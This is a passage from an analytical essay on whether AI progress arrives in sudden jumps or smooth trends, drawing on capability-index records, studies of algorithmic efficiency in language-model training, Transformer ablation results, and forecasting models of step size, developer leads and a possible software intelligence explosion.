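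| Model | Date | Score | Trend | Weeks early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, first score | 16 September | 166 | 165.8 | under 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, later score | 16 September | 169 | 165.8 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 23 |

The date for GPT-6 Astra is when Barry and Lee (2026) reported its score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October its score was 169. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new test results come in, and a three-point revision can move a model from on time to nearly three months early. The score of 174 comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

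Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend. This was unusual, since 174 is at the very top of the 90% prediction range for the next record, based on Epoch AI's line. AI Impacts' method, which starts from the last record instead of the fitted line, gives a smaller lead. At 14 points a year, the rise from 169 to 174 would take 130 days, but only 54 days had passed since 16 September, so the new record was about eleven weeks early. Starting from the earlier score of 166, it was about 22 weeks early.

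None of this comes near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. But ten years at the current rate is 140 points, and only about 120 points separate Fable 5.2 from the weakest model in Epoch AI's table, a small one from April 2023. A single release could advance by more than that whole range and still not count as a discontinuity. The same problem affects AI Impacts' verdict that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump in image recognition, where the two previous years of competition results had set a fast pace. In a field that moves quickly, the absence of a ten-year jump is very weak evidence that progress is smooth.

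The choice of earlier trend affects the result more than any of these releases does. Before the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Against that trend, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was roughly 16 months early in December 2024, and Fable 5.2 was more than four years early. Most of that four-year lead built up gradually, because the record had started rising faster. AI Impacts found several cases like this. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat the trend in flight speed by 19 years, but the more lasting change was that the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. A jump and a change of slope can start on the same day, so later data is needed to tell them apart.

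Whether a jump appears in this record also depends on how broad a field is measured. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points behind an older rival. Google's best recent score rose from 157 in early September to 166 in mid-October, a gain that would take nearly eight months at the record's usual pace. The overall record didn't change, because other companies' models already scored as high or higher.

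Some measures have not moved at all. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A chart that records only whether any model meets that standard is flat so far. It will jump when the first model succeeds, even if that model is only slightly better than the one before.

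### What a stated measure settles

Whether the curve jumped is a matter of fact once people have agreed on a measure, an earlier trend and a time interval. The interval is easy to forget. AI Impacts' record of book production has one figure for every fifty or hundred years, so two generations of steady growth in printing could appear as a single step. Two early improvements in cotton ginning, in 1747 and 1788, each appear to have come more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it may not know what happened before them.

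A short message took over a week to cross the Atlantic before somebody connected the ends of the 1858 telegraph cable, and less than a day afterwards. A historian can divide the cable into a thousand small improvements in copper, insulation and ships, but the drop in delivery time was just as sudden, even if "few large" and "many small" describe the same history.

A sudden jump in a measure of progress may not reflect an equally sudden change in the technology. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner and put the speed record for carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Yet aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually since 1903. The Wright brothers' machine flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed that record liners reached in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead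 of them if it had had the range of some 1,600 miles needed to cross. Gains in aeroplane speed could not affect the Atlantic record until aeroplanes had that range, so sixteen years of gains appeared in the record at once.

With the R-7, physics set the size of the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to go very fast to cross an ocean. Grace puts the minimum for the shortest Atlantic crossing at about 7,000 knots, compared with 288 for the fastest aircraft on the list at the time. However gradually rockets improved, the first one to cross would still break the record by a factor of more than twenty unless aircraft had caught up by then. Somebody who had plotted rocket speeds in the early 1950s, instead of crossing speeds, could have predicted the jump.

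## The test case of language-model training

Rocket speed increased gradually for years, but the record of ocean crossings shows a single jump with the R-7. In language-model training, one large change may instead have produced a record that looks like steady progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compiled that record in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They analyzed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each one predicts text from standard collections. They estimated that the computation a model needs to reach a given score had halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total reduction at 22,000-fold, or between 14 and 15 halvings.

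The estimate starts from a formula for how prediction error falls as models grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters.

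The steadiness of progress was therefore an assumption. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, including three in which the exponents α and β could differ or change. Those three predicted new results about as well as the version they chose. But if the exponents changed, better methods helped more at some scales than at others, and progress was not a constant yearly gain.

The rate was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. At eight months per halving, a 22,000-fold improvement takes about nine and a half years. Over the same period, the improvement would be nine million-fold at 5 months per halving and 300-fold at 14 months.

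### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the figure of 22,000. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older or rival version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Component | Its job | Gain from the newer version |
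|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Marks the order of the words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17× |
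| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments over time | under 1.05× |

These improvements are small, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with the older versions of four components (all but the optimizer). If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated the field before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

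The second shortfall mostly repeats the first, since both are by a factor of about 2.7. The four later changes interact with one another, but there is little sign that they interact with the Transformer itself. The size of the interaction is also uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, they measured gains of 2.7× and 5.9×.

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because nothing around it fits. Anyone who judged the modern engine by that test would overrate it, and the same is true of every other part.

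The kiln with the hot chamber and the dry clay behaves in the same way. Removing the chamber from the finished kiln cuts output by a factor of 8, and going back to wet clay cuts it by a factor of 2.5. The product of these factors is 20, but the two changes together raised output only tenfold. When the total gain in a removal experiment is smaller than the product of the separate effects, the likely reason is that the parts support one another. If the improvements were instead added one at a time to the old design, the same shortfall would suggest that they duplicate one another. The four changes seem less separate than they appear in the table.

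### Gains that grow with the budget

At this small scale, even generous assumptions give a total far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9× by other researchers' estimates for three things they hadn't tested: 2× for *mixture-of-experts* designs (which use only part of the network for each word), 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. The result is about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

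If Ho and colleagues' formula were literally true, the gain would be the same for a tiny model as for a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They fitted each family with a curve of the form

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

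This small difference compounds as computation increases. Ten times the computation cuts the Transformer's excess error by a factor of 10^0.093, or 1.24. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067) times as much computation, or about 24 times, for the same cut. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Within the range of the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at one level of error and 29× at a lower one.

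The Transformer is thus a *scale-dependent innovation*, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of computation used. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the gain from the four later changes depends little, if at all, on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. Under their rule, a tenfold increase in the budget means 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, by a little over three times each. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction saves almost nothing at 10^19 arithmetic operations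 and only 1.2× at 10^20, but would save about 18× at 10^24. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake may have gone uncorrected for two years because it hardly mattered until training runs became enormous, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

### Where the 3,360 comes from

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360×.

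| Change | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains in this record are very concentrated. "Everything else" is mostly the mixture-of-experts estimate of 2×, so all the component changes in the removal experiments together account for only about 1.3×. Gains that seem large in isolation, like 1.87× for normalization, add little to the total.

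Still, the shares depend on several choices about what to count. Gundlach and colleagues measured a well-scaled Transformer, which comes out about 1,300 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2023 budgets. They calculated, rather than measured, how much of that advantage a developer following Kaplan's rule would have lost. They acknowledge that for many historical models nobody knows which rule the developers followed. If a developer had never followed Kaplan's rule, the whole 88% would be credited to the Transformer.

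The total of 3,360 also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. If many small, unlisted improvements made up that remainder, the top two changes would hold 72% of the gain instead of 88%. Concentration also varies with budget. At the scale of the removal experiments, the switch from LSTM to Transformer gives about 6× of the 16× total (again counting mixture-of-experts as 2×), or roughly 65% of the gain on a log scale. A researcher with a small budget and a company with a large one would therefore get different answers about how much the biggest change contributed, and both could be right.

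Ho and colleagues' steady exponential and Gundlach and colleagues' two big changes, however, differ in more than wording. They predict different results for someone who trains a small model with the methods of 2012 and then with those of 2023. The steady exponential predicts that the newer methods need 22,000× less compute at any scale, but the experiments point to a reduction of less than 100× for a small model.

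### One record and two baselines

Scale-dependent innovations have an odd effect on measured rates of progress. A company could adopt a mixture-of-experts Transformer, discover nothing afterwards, and train the same design every year with about four times as much computation as the year before, matching the growth in computation used to train notable models.

The measured rate of improvement in the company's methods depends on the design they are compared with. Compared with an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses the whole network for every word, the company's design saves the same factor of 2 every year, so the saving grows by 0%. Compared with an LSTM, the saving grows each year because the budget does. Gundlach and colleagues put that growth at about 63% a year. The starting figure of 100× in the table is only for illustration.

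| Year | Computation | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 17 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 69 | 433× | 2× |

One historian could describe this as continuous progress at 63% a year, and another as a single old change that the company exploited by scaling up. They would agree about every model the company trained and every score it got, and in this case their descriptions differ only in the choice of baseline. The 63% figure is the right one for estimating how much compute an LSTM would need to match today's model, but it is not the rate at which anyone is finding better methods, which in this example is zero.

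Byrnes uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving time is largely an artifact of method. If the field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards, he says, the method would still show a further gain by 2025. A reader of his post objected that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same years, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, the method should show no progress after the switch. That's fair in principle, but the reader added that budgets and dates rise together so closely in the data that the result is very noisy. Transformers also replaced LSTMs in the middle of the period, so the method probably didn't separate the effects of time and scale.

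### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The figure of 352× is an extrapolation. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, pointed out in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He added that whether a gain depends on scale could itself depend on scale, and he wanted to see the experiments repeated with larger models.

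Small errors in the exponents change the total a great deal over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves in place at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. In an earlier version of their paper, they estimated the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure.

The log shares vary much less than the total. If everything else stays at 2.6×, the two scale-dependent changes account for 85% to 91% of the gain across that range, and they accounted for 89% in the earlier version. A reader can therefore be fairly sceptical of the 3,360× total and still accept that most of the gain came from two changes, provided that the curves stay straight.

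There are two reasons to doubt the curves. First, researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that thorough tuning at every size might have given the LSTM a steeper curve, which would reduce the Transformer's share. Second, they assume that the value of the four later changes does not vary with the budget. If the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the value of those changes would nearly double between 10^16 operations and the budgets of 2023, though it would still be far below the Transformer's.

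### Whether "the Transformer" is one improvement

Gilfillan would have been suspicious that the largest item in the record has a single name, the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design and described it as "based solely on attention mechanisms". An LSTM is *recurrent*, meaning that it goes through a text in order and keeps a running memory. In *self-attention*, each position in the text draws directly on the others, so a computer can process them all at once. But the Transformer also had other new features, some of which work well in a recurrent network.

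*How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018) added those features to a recurrent translation system step by step. The scores below are for English to German on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 23.8 |
| + several attention "heads" working in parallel | 24.4 |
| + position encodings | 24.1 |
| + normalization | 24.0 |
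| + attention to the source sentence in every layer | 25.5 |
| + extra feed-forward layers | 26.7 |
| Transformer (self-attention replaces recurrence) | 27.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement came before self-attention. (The baseline matters again. Domhan also tested a stronger recurrent system that started at 25.5, and from there the share is a little over half.)

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) rebuilt an LSTM translation system with techniques that had arrived with the Transformer and other recent designs. It scored 41.00 on English to French, against 40.73 for a large Transformer and 38.95 for the best earlier LSTM system. On these translation tests, at least, the advantage that people credited to the Transformer's architecture came largely from the techniques that accompanied it.

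So "the Transformer" names a bundle, but that doesn't mean the bundle can be divided at will. Chen and colleagues also removed techniques one at a time. Without multiple attention heads, the LSTM lost about 0.6 points and the Transformer 0.9. Without normalization, training broke down in both, though they thought they could have trained without it after readjusting other parts of the system. Domhan had found that adding normalization made his system very slightly worse. A historian would therefore give normalization no credit based on Domhan's table, but all the credit based on Chen and colleagues' removal test. Some pieces of the bundle were improvements in their own right, because LSTMs gained from them separately. Normalization seems closer to one part of an indivisible change.

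These translation experiments compared systems at roughly one scale, but the Transformer's 72% comes from the way its advantage grows with scale. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on which part of the Transformer is responsible. The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, alternates its layers as a Transformer does but has a recurrent memory in place of self-attention. Beck and colleagues trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, on budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 operations. At every budget in that range, the best xLSTMs had lower error than the best Transformers.

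Self-attention therefore can't be necessary for good scaling. Beck and colleagues' comparison may favor the xLSTM somewhat, since they trained both kinds of model by a recipe derived from earlier xLSTM work. It also doesn't show how much of the old LSTM's handicap came from its memory, which the xLSTM redesigned, and how much came from the layers around it. To find out, somebody would have to measure the scaling exponent after each of Domhan's steps. Until then, 352× is the value of all the parts together, and there is no good way to divide it among them.

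### Better data or better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data. They measured the error in predicting a fixed collection of text, which isn't well suited to judging such improvements because a model trained on similar text has an advantage that may have little to do with how useful the model is.

An experiment from September 2026 used a different measure. The experimenters took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

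The experimenters summarized this by saying that data had brought 3.24 times as much efficiency gain as models. That is simply 12.0 divided by 3.7. For gains that multiply, the ratio of the logarithms is a better comparison:

log 12.0 / log 3.7 = 1.9

Data still comes out ahead, but by less than two to one.

Even the 1.9 assumes that the two gains multiply to about 44×, but together they produced much less. The experimenters measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair, or about 15× over six years. Their error bars on the yearly figure, 1.49 to 1.65, correspond to a six-year improvement of about 11× to 20×.

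This fits poorly with their conclusion that the gains were mostly independent, which they based on finding that adding a "recipe effect" to a "data effect" accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. But independence in test scores doesn't guarantee that savings in computation will multiply, since the same rise in score can take much more computation at one level than at another. Noise may also have contributed, because the experimenters ran each combination in the full grid only once. The measured total is about 15×, and how to divide it between recipes and data is partly a matter of convention. If each separate gain is measured from the 2019 pair, recipes account for 8% of the total's logarithm when data is counted first and 48% when recipes are counted first.

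The result is consistent with the large share for the Transformer. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' list came before this record begins. The small budgets also matter. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from poorer text too. They also think that newer recipes were mainly useful for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't show up in a test at 10^19 operations.

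### Counting the multipliers

People inside the leading companies describe more frequent improvements than Gundlach and colleagues' table shows. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei lists small, medium and very large compute multipliers and guesses that together they amounted to about 4× a year by early 2025. A 2020 paper from his team had suggested 1.68× a year. Two medium multipliers a year would produce the 4× rate, as would seven or eight small ones a year or a very large one every 20 months.

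Amodei's 2× multiplier halves the cost of a training run whether the run costs $10 million or $100 million, so he is describing improvements that don't depend on scale. In the tests Gundlach and colleagues ran themselves, no change of that kind reached even 2×.

Byrnes found Amodei's rate hard to believe. Seven years at 4× a year would compound to about 16,000×, and the field used Transformers throughout that period. Readers replied that Amodei was giving the current rate, and that earlier rates could have been lower. Byrnes accepted this up to a point, but he thought the claim still implied at least 3,000×. He suspects that some of the multipliers come from repairs that keep new chips busy, which a company could easily count twice.

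His own estimate is much lower. He thinks better learning methods, apart from the Transformer, have brought a gain of perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats other improvements separately. Techniques for handling long texts are probably very important, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. Engineering for particular hardware can save a lot, but only up to a limit, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Better data improves what models can do, and methods such as training a model to reason at length change what it is for, so "efficiency" no longer describes the gain well.

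One reader thought this understated the number of improvements and listed more than a dozen from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, supposedly gave a gain of about 2× by itself. A coauthor replied that the study stopped in 2023 and that the later innovations were important but outside its scope. That is a good defense of the paper, but it also means the 72% figure doesn't cover what has happened since.

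Byrnes checked his categories against a real case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a saving of about 600×. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% |
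| Engineering for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |

He guessed the factors and chose them to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. But no category accounts for more than a third of the gain, and each contains many separate changes. The history of language models looks like many modest improvements if the baseline is GPT-2, but like one enormous improvement if it is an LSTM. Amodei and Gundlach and colleagues may therefore disagree partly because they start in different years. This does not explain Byrnes's dispute with Amodei, since both have in mind the period after the Transformer.

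In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho questioned what his 2024 estimate had measured. His model assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which he now called clearly false. Parker Whitfill had argued that correcting for this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Ho still thought the true rate, counting all stages of training, was probably faster than his old estimate. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×.

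He found that number puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, that implies a millionfold gain, yet the two designs don't look very different. He thought better data and the scaling of a few old innovations were likely explanations, but he wasn't sure that either was enough.

Some of the data gains also depend partly on which computation is counted. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the computation, but that 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Scaling can't fully explain recent progress. Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and gains that depend on more computation should have slowed when that growth did.

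## What the distinction changes in a forecast

The record of language-model training shows how much past improvements helped. A forecaster also has to guess when the next ones will arrive, and that guess depends on their size, even if everyone agrees on the average rate of progress.

Suppose two fields each cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year on average. Each improvement is a 10% gain in the first field and a tenfold gain in the second, and improvements arrive randomly and independently. The growth formula λ ln γ implies that the first field must find about 11.5 improvements a year (ln 3 / ln 1.1) and the second 0.48, or one every 25 months.

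With random, independent arrivals, the number of improvements in t years has a variance equal to its average, λt. Each improvement adds ln γ to the logarithm of the total gain, so

variance of the logarithm = λt × (ln γ)²

The average of the logarithm is λt × ln γ, so the variance is that average multiplied by ln γ. For the same average growth, the variance is therefore proportional to ln γ, the size of a step on the log scale. A tenfold step is about 24 times as large as a 10% step on that scale, so the variance is about 24 times as large and the standard deviation (its square root) about 4.9 times as large.

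| | 10% steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps in a year | 11.5 | 0.48 |
| One standard deviation after a year, as a factor | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Chance of no step in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 62% |
| Chance of no step in three years | negligible | 24% |
| Chance of a hundredfold gain or more in a year | negligible | 8% |

In a year, the first field will usually improve by a factor of between 2.2 and 4.1. The second can't improve by a factor anywhere near 3, because its yearly factor is always 1 (no improvement), 10, 100 or a higher power of 10.

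### Improvements that arrive together

If the 10% improvements arrive in batches of 24, each batch is equivalent to one tenfold step for a forecaster, even though an engineer could still list the improvements one by one. The field advances by a factor of 9.85 about 0.48 times a year. One standard deviation after a year is again a factor of 4.9, and the chance of three years without progress is again 24%.

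Batches can form because the parts are useless until the last one is in place, as with the jet engine, or because a company holds improvements back until its next large training run. Even rare batches can matter. If half of the 10% improvements arrive singly and half in batches of 24, single arrivals outnumber batches by 24 to 1, and the history looks like a long run of small changes with an occasional burst, but one standard deviation after a year is still a factor of 3.1. If the 10% improvements bunched only as much as ordinary English patents did, with about six times the variance expected from chance, the factor would rise from 1.4 to 2.2.

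Large steps can be easy to predict. If tenfold improvements came exactly every 25 months, a forecaster could predict the date of the next one from the date of the last.

So the forecast depends on whether one improvement makes others more likely to arrive at the same time, and we can't tell that from whether the improvements are described as "many small" or "few large". Two people could agree to call all 24 improvements small but disagree about whether they will arrive together, and they could find out who was right within a few years.

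### Extending a trend

Many AI forecasts extend past trends. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability, notes that efficiency has improved exponentially for about a decade. It treats each gain as equivalent to having more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that training methods will use computation two to six times more efficiently each year.

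Over four years, a rate of 2× a year compounds to 16×, and a rate of 6× a year to about 1,300×. A forecaster who settles on 3× a year expects 81×. If progress comes in independent 10% steps, luck will typically move that figure up or down by a factor of 1.9, so most of the uncertainty is about the average rate, and better measurement of past progress would reduce it. If progress comes in independent tenfold steps, luck will typically move the figure by a factor of 24, and better measurement would not reduce that uncertainty.

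A forecast based on a smooth trend can also miss rare large steps. Suppose small steps double efficiency in a field every year, and a tenfold step arrives every 5.7 years on average, so that efficiency triples each year over the long run. The chance of five years without a tenfold step is 41%. Someone with data from only those five years would measure a doubling every year and project a gain of about 1,000× over the next decade, while the long-run rate implies 59,000×.

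The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called sudden, large and broad improvements in algorithms rare and hard to forecast by extrapolating past trends. Statistical studies of benchmark scores suggest that such improvements are unlikely but can't rule them out. The 2026 edition distinguishes overall performance, which has improved steadily, from specific abilities, which can appear without warning. For example, models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

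The 2026 edition also sets out four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD. In one, progress stalls, possibly for lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. In another, significant breakthroughs help it accelerate. The report describes all four as plausible and notes little expert consensus on which is most likely. Someone who expects small, independent steps has less reason to worry that algorithms will cause either extreme, though money, energy or data still could.

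Safety plans depend on the same judgment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that ordinary scaling won't produce a large discontinuity in AI capability, partly because large jumps are rare in technology generally. This fits AI Impacts' finding that ten events caused all the large, robust jumps in its 38 trends. The plan can tolerate a sudden improvement that is neither too large nor too general, and it calls for wider safety margins when progress is less predictable.

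Suppose a developer tests its AI for dangerous abilities every six months and wants a margin that progress between tests will exceed no more than 1% of the time. The margin has to cover an efficiency gain of about 3.1× in the imaginary field with 10% steps and 100× in the one with tenfold steps, although average growth is the same in both.

### Whether one developer can pull far ahead

Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky was largely about who would gain from rapid progress. Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could replace most human workers, but he expected it all over the world, among many systems of similar ability, because he thought most innovations are too small to put one team far ahead. Whether one system comes to dominate affects which safety work is most useful. If one does, giving it stable values may be enough. If there are many, somebody also has to govern the rest. That would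 need strong global governance, which Hanson thought was a lot to ask for any time soon.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI able to improve its own design would behave unlike earlier technology. Its improvements would either fade out or build on one another and accelerate sharply, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also took the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share most of their DNA, as weak evidence of a threshold for general intelligence. His argument about self-improvement conflicts with the assumption that improvements arrive independently, since each one brings the next sooner, but it doesn't require any single improvement to be large.

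Even without such a loop, step size affects how far apart developers end up. Suppose two companies each become three times as efficient per year on average, work independently and share nothing. The chance that one is at least ten times as efficient as the other after a year is less than one in a million if progress comes in 10% steps, and 52% if it comes in tenfold steps.

Copying reduces these leads. If each company can copy the other's improvements after six months, only the discoveries of the past six months separate them, and the chance of a tenfold gap at any given time falls to 34%. If copying takes a month, the chance is about 7.5%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. The Transformer, the largest step in the record of language models, also spread quickly. Google researchers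 published it in 2017, and by 2019 OpenAI had built GPT-2 on it.

A developer can also build a large lead from small steps if it finds them faster. If two companies start out equally efficient, and one improves fourfold a year while the other improves threefold, the first will be about ten times as efficient after eight years, even if neither makes a breakthrough. Hanson's case against a runaway leader therefore depends on steps being small and also on rivals discovering them at similar rates or being able to copy them.

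Whether a lead lasts also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on computation grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget that gains only from better chips and methods. They prove that the gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. The gap persists or grows on many measures without a limit.

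Suppose two models start with an error rate of 32%. The leader halves its error rate every year, and the follower halves its own every two years.

| Year | Leader's errors | Follower's errors | Gap in score | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2 |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 |
| 8 | 0.125% | 2% | 1.9 points | 16 |

Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the leading model is pulling away. A programmer who checks every piece of work before using it may care about the score, and will see the two models becoming more alike. Someone who wants to leave a model to work alone for as long as possible cares about the ratio, and will see the gap widen every year.

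### What the record says about Hanson and Yudkowsky

In a later online exchange about whether Hanson or Yudkowsky had been right, one participant thought that AI looked much more like Hanson's many small insights, and cited OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little things. Another replied that this sounded confused, because the main difference was far more computation and the engineering needed to use it. The first participant admitted being confused, suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky were too, and separated four claims that the dispute might be about.

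One claim is that AI methods improve incrementally. The participant found this too vague to score, and the history of language models illustrates the problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for most of the gain over the LSTM, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but most of the benefit came gradually, as budgets grew, which fits Hanson's.

Another claim is that many people in different places and at different times make the improvements. The record clearly supports Hanson on this. The Transformer came from Google, DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had proposed, and Chinese companies have published many of the recent refinements. This claim also bears most directly on whether one developer can pull ahead, because a company that makes a small part of the discoveries has to rely on everyone else's.

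The participant gave Yudkowsky the advantage on the claim that AI in its final form will have a simple, elegant design. The nanochat project, which matches GPT-2 for $73, is some evidence that a system can become simpler once people understand it. But GPT-2 is far from AI's final form. A simple design might even help Hanson's case, since rivals could copy it easily.

The remaining claim is that people can tell a deep insight from a clever trick in advance. The participant associated this claim with Yudkowsky but thought that people often can't tell. Scale-dependent innovations support that doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that their benefits are hard to see in small experiments. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. This uncertainty makes it harder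 for a company to monopolize the important ideas, since it may not know which ones to keep secret. Its rivals may also be slow to see which ones to copy.

### Research without more computation

The most consequential forecast is about what happens if AI takes over AI research. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems find better methods for building AI, those methods produce more or smarter AI researchers, and progress accelerates even without more chips.

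Researchers often summarize the strength of this loop with a number r. When total research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, each takes 26% longer, and progress slows.

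Estimates of r are uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. They also come from a period when training runs kept growing, and much of the measured gain may have depended on that growth. Forethought illustrates this with a projection to 2025 based on work by Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency rose 21,400× as computation grew, doubling about every 7 months, but would have risen 155×, doubling about every 13 months, if computation had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the 155× still comes from the Transformer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also points out that people can find each idea only once. AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and data.

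Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mainly argues that a shortage of data wouldn't stop the loop. But it accepts that r would be half as large if progress were half as fast with training computation fixed, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. In the example above, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

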